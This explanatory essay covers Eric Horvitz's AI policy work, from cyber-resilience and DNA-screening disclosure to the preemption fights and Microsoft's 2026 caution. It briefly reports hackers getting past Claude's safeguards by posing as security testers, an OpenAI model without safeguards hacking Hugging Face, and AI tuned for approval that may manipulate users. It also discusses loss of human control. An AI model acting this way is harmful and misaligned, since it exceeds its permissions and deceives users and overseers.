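Horvitz wrote little in his statement about defenders using AI to find flaws before attackers did. Lohn discussed this at the hearing and saw the difficulty more clearly. He warned that the world could become more dangerous if AI found flaws faster than organizations installed fixes, which they often delay for fear of breaking their systems. He also suggested reviving DARPA's contest. DARPA did so, and in the 2025 final the competing systems found 18 real flaws in addition to those the organizers had planted.

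Delaying updates becomes more dangerous as AI finds more flaws, though the fear that an update will break systems is reasonable. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported also bears out Horvitz's warning that attackers would manipulate AI systems through their inputs. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting their work as legitimate security testing. But they relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, which supports Lohn's view that attackers can do a lot with older methods.

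### Infrastructure that survives an attack

Toward the end of the 2022 hearing, Horvitz asked the senators to imagine an enemy using AI to plan a coordinated attack on several infrastructure systems at once. PCAST's *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (February 2024) also addressed attacks on infrastructure. Horvitz led the report's working group with Phil Venables, the head of information security at Google Cloud. Cyber-physical resilience is the ability of computer-run infrastructure, such as power and water, to keep providing essential services when parts of it fail or are attacked. The council assumed that some attacks will succeed however good the defenses are, so it argued that operators should plan to limit the damage and recover quickly.

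The council made four groups of recommendations:

- **Performance goals.** Each sector should define the minimum service that it must maintain in a crisis. A water utility, for instance, might promise to keep supplying hospitals while its control computers were down. Operators should also test themselves under stress and measure their readiness in advance, for example by how long a complete restart takes.
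- **Research.** The government should create a national observatory to map how infrastructure systems depend on one another, and coordinate its research on resilience.
- **Government capacity.** The agencies responsible for each sector need more staff and clearer authority. The council also wanted a stronger Cyber Safety Review Board.
- **Industry accountability.** Executives and boards should answer for resilience, and suppliers should design it into their products.

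The goals would make failures easier to see. Many companies can report how many attacks they blocked, but a city can't learn from that count how long it would be without water after a successful one. The observatory is riskier. Planners need a map of which single failures would disable several services, but attackers would want it too, so its value would depend on keeping it secret from them.

### Patient safety and AI in research

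Horvitz also co-led the working group for *A Transformational Effort on Patient Safety* (September 2023) with the medical-device entrepreneur Joe Kiani. Most of the report is about federal leadership and proven ways of preventing harm in hospitals. It also proposes research on AI systems that could identify patients at risk and warn staff before an error hurts someone. Horvitz had made a similar case to senators in 2016, when he said AI could serve as a safety net for hospital patients by catching mistakes and called it "a sleeping giant for healthcare".

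He had less influence over *Supercharging Research* (April 2024), the council's report on AI in science. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene led that group, and Horvitz was a member. The council recommended that the government:

1. share computing power and other basic AI resources widely, including through the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computers, data and models;
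2. give approved researchers secure access to more federal data;
3. fund basic and applied AI research that brings together universities, companies and government laboratories;
4. adopt principles of responsible and transparent AI use at every stage of research;
5. encourage scientists to try new ways of working with AI assistants.

The first two match requests Horvitz had made earlier. He asked for access to government data in 2016, and in 2022 he told senators that academic researchers lacked computing power.

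### After the change of administration

The research proposals fared best after President Trump took office in January 2025. The National AI Research Resource continued, and the administration backed it in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). That November, Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine federal scientific data, computing power and AI models in a program called the Genesis Mission. The program resembles what the council had advised, but many scientists and companies had wanted something similar, and Trump had already abolished Biden's council.

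The infrastructure recommendations lost some of the institutions they relied on. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. In March, it ended the advisory framework that had let infrastructure companies discuss threats with officials in private. In patient safety, the health department announced the same month that it would merge the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the main federal funder of research on medical errors, into a new office.

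## Horvitz's positions on governing frontier AI

Horvitz has set out most of his views on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in papers, talks and interviews outside his government posts. He has been interested longest in the loss of human control over AI, which he asked other researchers to study about a decade before he joined the NSCAI.

### Why study loss of control

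In 2008, as president of the AAAI, Horvitz commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. The AAAI asked the panel to consider how realistic public fears about AI were, and whether policies should constrain the behavior of autonomous systems. The panelists discussed these questions for several months by email and phone, then met at Asilomar in February 2009.

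Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel as a group doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. Some panelists wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Even so, the panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. It also recommended preparing for malicious software that used AI, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no real cases.

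Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had favored careful study but saw no great urgency. He wrote that many AI researchers changed their minds about five years afterwards, mainly because computers were beginning to interpret images well.

Horvitz's own argument, which he made in a later NPR interview, is meant to persuade people who still think loss of control is unlikely:

1. The chance of losing control of advanced AI may be low, but it is not zero.
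2. The cost would be extreme.
3. Early research could show how large the danger is and how to reduce it, for far less than the possible loss.
4. So the research is worth paying for now.

Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the loss would be $100 trillion. The expected loss is then $100 billion, and research that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth up to $10 billion. The third premise, that research can reduce the danger, is essential because without it a larger danger would not make the research more useful.

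One objection is that remote dangers draw attention away from present ones. In 2016, the Obama White House concluded that some attention to harmful superintelligence was prudent, but that such concerns "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". It thought the best preparation was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety. The quoted passage appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies these dangers.

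Horvitz can reply that he was asking for a share of the research budget, and that the White House also supported research on longer-term capabilities. Methods for verifying AI behavior would be useful in hospitals and aircraft even if nobody ever lost control of AI. This is a good argument for research, but it would not justify something as expensive as halting AI development. That decision depends on whether the chance of losing control is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and Horvitz designed his argument to work without an estimate.

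### "Now, Later, and Lasting"

Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the Asilomar study led to the One Hundred Year Study on AI. The new study's first panel, chaired by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took little interest in loss of control. The panel wrote in its 2016 report that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. In April 2024, Stone joined Horvitz and two other leaders of the study, Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith, in asking for scrutiny of "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems".

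That request is part of a list of ten priorities that Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Now, Later, and Lasting*, proposed for researchers, companies and governments:

1. **Scientific foundations:** learn how AI systems work and why new abilities sometimes appear suddenly.
2. **Safety, reliability and equity:** fund more research, and get the companies with the largest models to share more about them.
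3. **Regulation:** use audits and laws to encourage developers to report and deal with unexpected abilities.
4. **Disinformation:** counter deception and impersonation with technology and law.
5. **Resources:** give university researchers better access to computing power, data and models.
6. **Vibrancy of the academy:** keep talented people in universities.
7. **Jobs and the economy:** track AI's effects on work and share the gains widely.
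8. **Diplomacy:** negotiate international norms.
9. **Deep currents:** study slow psychological and cultural effects, such as dependence on AI companions.
10. **Catastrophic outcomes:** investigate the worst dangers and prevent them.

Under catastrophic outcomes, Horvitz and his co-authors make their strongest request to governments, for laws that would block the deployment of powerful AI systems that fall short of standards of due diligence. This is a considerable change from his 2016 testimony, in which he asked for no law specific to AI. He was still on President Biden's science council in April 2024, but the council did not write the list.

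The proposal doesn't define a powerful system, list what a developer must check or name anyone to judge the result, so it could fit either a law that let companies certify their own models or one that required a government license. A rule about deployment would also do little about harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it.

On regulation, the four authors concentrate on reporting because they expect new abilities to emerge as models grow. A regulator can't list every dangerous ability in advance if even the developer doesn't know what the next model will be able to do. But developers have commercial reasons to withhold bad news, so a reporting law would need either penalties for failing to report or auditors with access to the models.

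Horvitz and his co-authors want diplomatic talks with every country, including authoritarian ones, and international norms that prohibit uses of AI that endanger human rights. They don't explain how anyone would enforce the norms. The NSCAI had less faith in such promises and expected Russia and China to break a treaty on autonomous weapons. To address disinformation, Horvitz and his co-authors suggest exploring new laws alongside content provenance, provided the laws protect civil liberties.

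They acknowledge that the recommendations are broad and meant to start discussion. Horvitz has been more specific about support for universities. He was one of the few senior executives to publicly criticize the Trump administration's cuts to academic research, according to a Financial Times story reproduced in telecomlive's *Microsoft chief scientist Eric Horvitz is among rare senior executives*. He warned that the cuts could hand America's lead in AI to rivals such as China.

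### The proposed ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states and localities from regulating AI for ten years (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*). The next month, a British newspaper quoted Horvitz as an opponent of the ban, then corrected the story.

The original headline of The Guardian's *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist* had Horvitz saying the ban would "hold us back". He had used those words at an AAAI seminar, but to describe what opponents say about regulation. He wanted scientists to tell governments that guidance, regulation and controls, done properly, can make the field advance faster. The newspaper published its correction on 24 June 2025.

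Horvitz therefore rejected one of the main arguments for the ban, but he does not oppose the ban itself in the corrected article. The first version also quoted him as saying that bans on regulation "could be at odds with making good progress", but the newspaper removed that line.

His argument is plausible for products that need public trust. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic system until someone independent has tested it, and a common testing standard would let it buy sooner. But regulation can be slow and badly designed, so the condition that it be "done properly" is important.

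According to some accounts, Horvitz also argued that limits on state laws would give governments fewer chances to test and refine their approaches to AI. For example, if one state required audits and another required only disclosure, Congress could compare the results before writing a national law. The Guardian's quotations don't include this argument, so his wording is less certain.

The best case for a single national rule is that a company offers the same AI model in every state, so fifty sets of requirements could contradict one another, and the strictest state could decide what everyone in the country gets. Supporters of the ban on state rules also feared that regulation would help China win the race to human-level AI. But the 2025 clause would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, the security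 expert Bruce Schneier asked why Congress should restrain the states when it seemed unable to pass protections of its own. A national law with real safety requirements would answer that objection and be compatible with everything Horvitz said at the seminar.

Microsoft wanted federal law to override state law, at least in part. The Financial Times reported that the company had joined Google, Meta and Amazon in lobbying the Senate for the ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Microsoft at first declined to comment to The Guardian. Fred Humphries, its head of US government affairs, then said that it supported federal pre-emption on the safety and security of frontier models, while leaving states free to act in areas they have traditionally regulated. The policy he described was narrower than the ban, and he neither confirmed nor denied the lobbying.

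The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the clause, after 17 Republican governors objected to it. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. EPIC, the privacy group that had sued the NSCAI, has contested each federal attempt since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

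In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a compromise draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 clause, it would give the public something in return for the lost state rules. House Democrats still opposed it within hours, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

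According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, and Colorado's AI law was being fought over in court. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expected the varied state laws to survive the Democratic gains in that November's elections, though she thought the new Congress might agree on a federal standard. So at the end of 2026, states can still pass and enforce AI laws, but the federal government may sue them.

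### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Horvitz's research on biosecurity shows how he prefers to handle a dangerous discovery. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything harmful. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop, Horvitz and his colleagues began a project in which they found, in computer-based studies, that AI tools for protein design produced altered versions of harmful proteins that the software failed to recognize.

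Horvitz and his colleagues told the people who could fix the weakness in DNA screening before they told the public. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz explained that they took this approach from cybersecurity, where researchers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and others to test and improve the screening. Companies around the world adopted the improvements, and the team published its research in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

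Publication created another problem, because the details that let scientists check the work could also help an attacker. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed about how much to release. It gave the sensitive data and software to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Anyone who wants access has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. More hazardous material is in a more restricted tier. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, and the team gave it an endowment to keep the program running.

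The arrangement worked quickly and needed no new law. However, it leaves a private committee to decide which scientists may fully check a published result. Better screening software also doesn't help when a company doesn't screen its orders.

Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that most screening of DNA orders is still voluntary and uneven. Microsoft supports the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening mandatory and enforce it. The bill is fairly narrow, since it would regulate DNA orders and leave most research alone.

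Horvitz thinks other fields could copy the system of restricted access. The screening would be harder to copy. Someone who designs a dangerous protein on a computer usually needs a supplier to make the DNA, so a check at that point can stop a design from any AI model. Someone who uses AI to write false news stories or attack a computer network doesn't need a similar supplier.

### The 2026 warning about understanding AI

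In June 2024, Horvitz (2024) wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* that AI models' abilities were emerging faster than scientists' understanding of them. He described this as an exciting time for research. Two years later, he and the computer scientist Robert West treated the same gap as a danger in a *Science* editorial. They warned that the window to understand AI was narrowing, and Udinmwen (2026) brought the warning to a wider audience in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*.

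Horvitz and West argue that AI may come to understand people better while people understand AI less. A system that is part of someone's daily life can learn their preferences and the fears, doubts and need to belong behind them. If its developer has trained it to win approval or hold attention, it may make life so smooth that its users gradually become less curious and less skeptical. People could then come to depend on systems "that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). Horvitz and West call for sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible.

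This is a slower kind of loss of control than the intelligence explosion that the Asilomar panel discussed. It can happen without a machine that escapes, if people keep handing over decisions until taking them back becomes impractical. For example, a hospital that has reorganized its work around an AI system can't easily switch the system off while researchers find out how it reaches its conclusions.

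Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, relying on trials that show the drugs are safe and effective. Past test results are a weaker guide to an AI model's behavior because the model can change with every update and adapt its responses to each user, including to persuade them, while a drug stays the same after its trial.

Complete understanding is probably impossible for models of this size. Pettersen suggests a more modest standard: people should be able to investigate and challenge a system at the level its use requires. A doctor wouldn't need to trace every calculation, but would need to know what information an assessment used, how uncertain it was and who was responsible for a mistake. The Key Considerations already recommended much of this for national-security agencies. Pettersen's standard would make individual decisions easier to question, but it wouldn't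 give scientists the deeper knowledge of AI models that Horvitz has been asking for since 2024.

### Microsoft's calls for caution, and the question of pace

Microsoft's public position has moved closer to Horvitz's. In 2023, its president, Brad Smith, said that AI was not an existential risk but needed human oversight (Pitchers, 2023, *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*). In July 2026, Smith complained to Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The government had just used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models worldwide. Smith agreed that officials should act on the security concern but thought they had used the wrong tool (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*).

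On 14 September 2026, the company's model-building division, Microsoft AI, published a code of conduct for its models. The code forbids designing models to escape human control or deceive users, and it requires models to leave a task unfinished if finishing it would break the rules. It was partly meant to prevent incidents like the one in which an OpenAI model, running without its usual safeguards, hacked the AI startup Hugging Face. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the division, said development had to continue with more caution and that there was "no flat stop", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026).

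In October, Smith went further and called for global regulation, with an emergency brake for AI developers and reports of safety incidents. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* that Smith said AI faced lighter safety rules than milk.

Much of this resembles the failsafe designs, developer reporting and international norms that Horvitz and his co-authors called for in April 2024. He advises Microsoft on AI safety through the Aether Committee, but the resemblance doesn't show that he persuaded the company, because a series of security incidents had also made caution more popular across the industry. Claims Journal attributes the code to Microsoft AI and doesn't mention Horvitz.

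The code is also weaker than the law Horvitz and his co-authors proposed, because Microsoft wrote the code, can change it and will not start using it to guide its models until 2027. The company hopes to catch up with the leading developers by then, so it has a commercial interest in rules that would also slow its rivals.

Horvitz has suggested that developers can't be responsible for everything. At Stanford in February 2026, he said that AI companies would at some point "become like electric power companies". The student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, took this to mean that they can't guarantee safety in every use of their models (*Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, 2026). The comparison is reasonable when a hospital uses a sound model carelessly. It also suits Microsoft, which would rather not be held responsible for its customers' mistakes. But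 power companies have to meet strict safety rules, so the comparison is not an argument against regulating AI developers.

Horvitz does not appear to have taken a public position on whether developers should deliberately slow down, even after leading AI companies pledged to do so in September 2026. In 2015, he signed a Future of Life Institute open letter that called for research on making AI safe and beneficial but did not call for a slower pace. Microsoft's 2026 biosecurity article says that concerns about biology are "not a reason to slow innovation", which reveals little about his view of frontier models in general.

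Horvitz's older case for research assumed that loss of control might be unlikely. At the 2025 seminar where Horvitz defended regulation, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AI's own creators put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 30%. If they are right, Horvitz's reasoning would support much more expensive precautions.

The pace of AI has also changed since 2009. Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some genetic research. In 2009, they stressed that the biologists had faced rapid developments that needed an urgent response, whereas AI was advancing gradually and many AI researchers found the pace disappointing.
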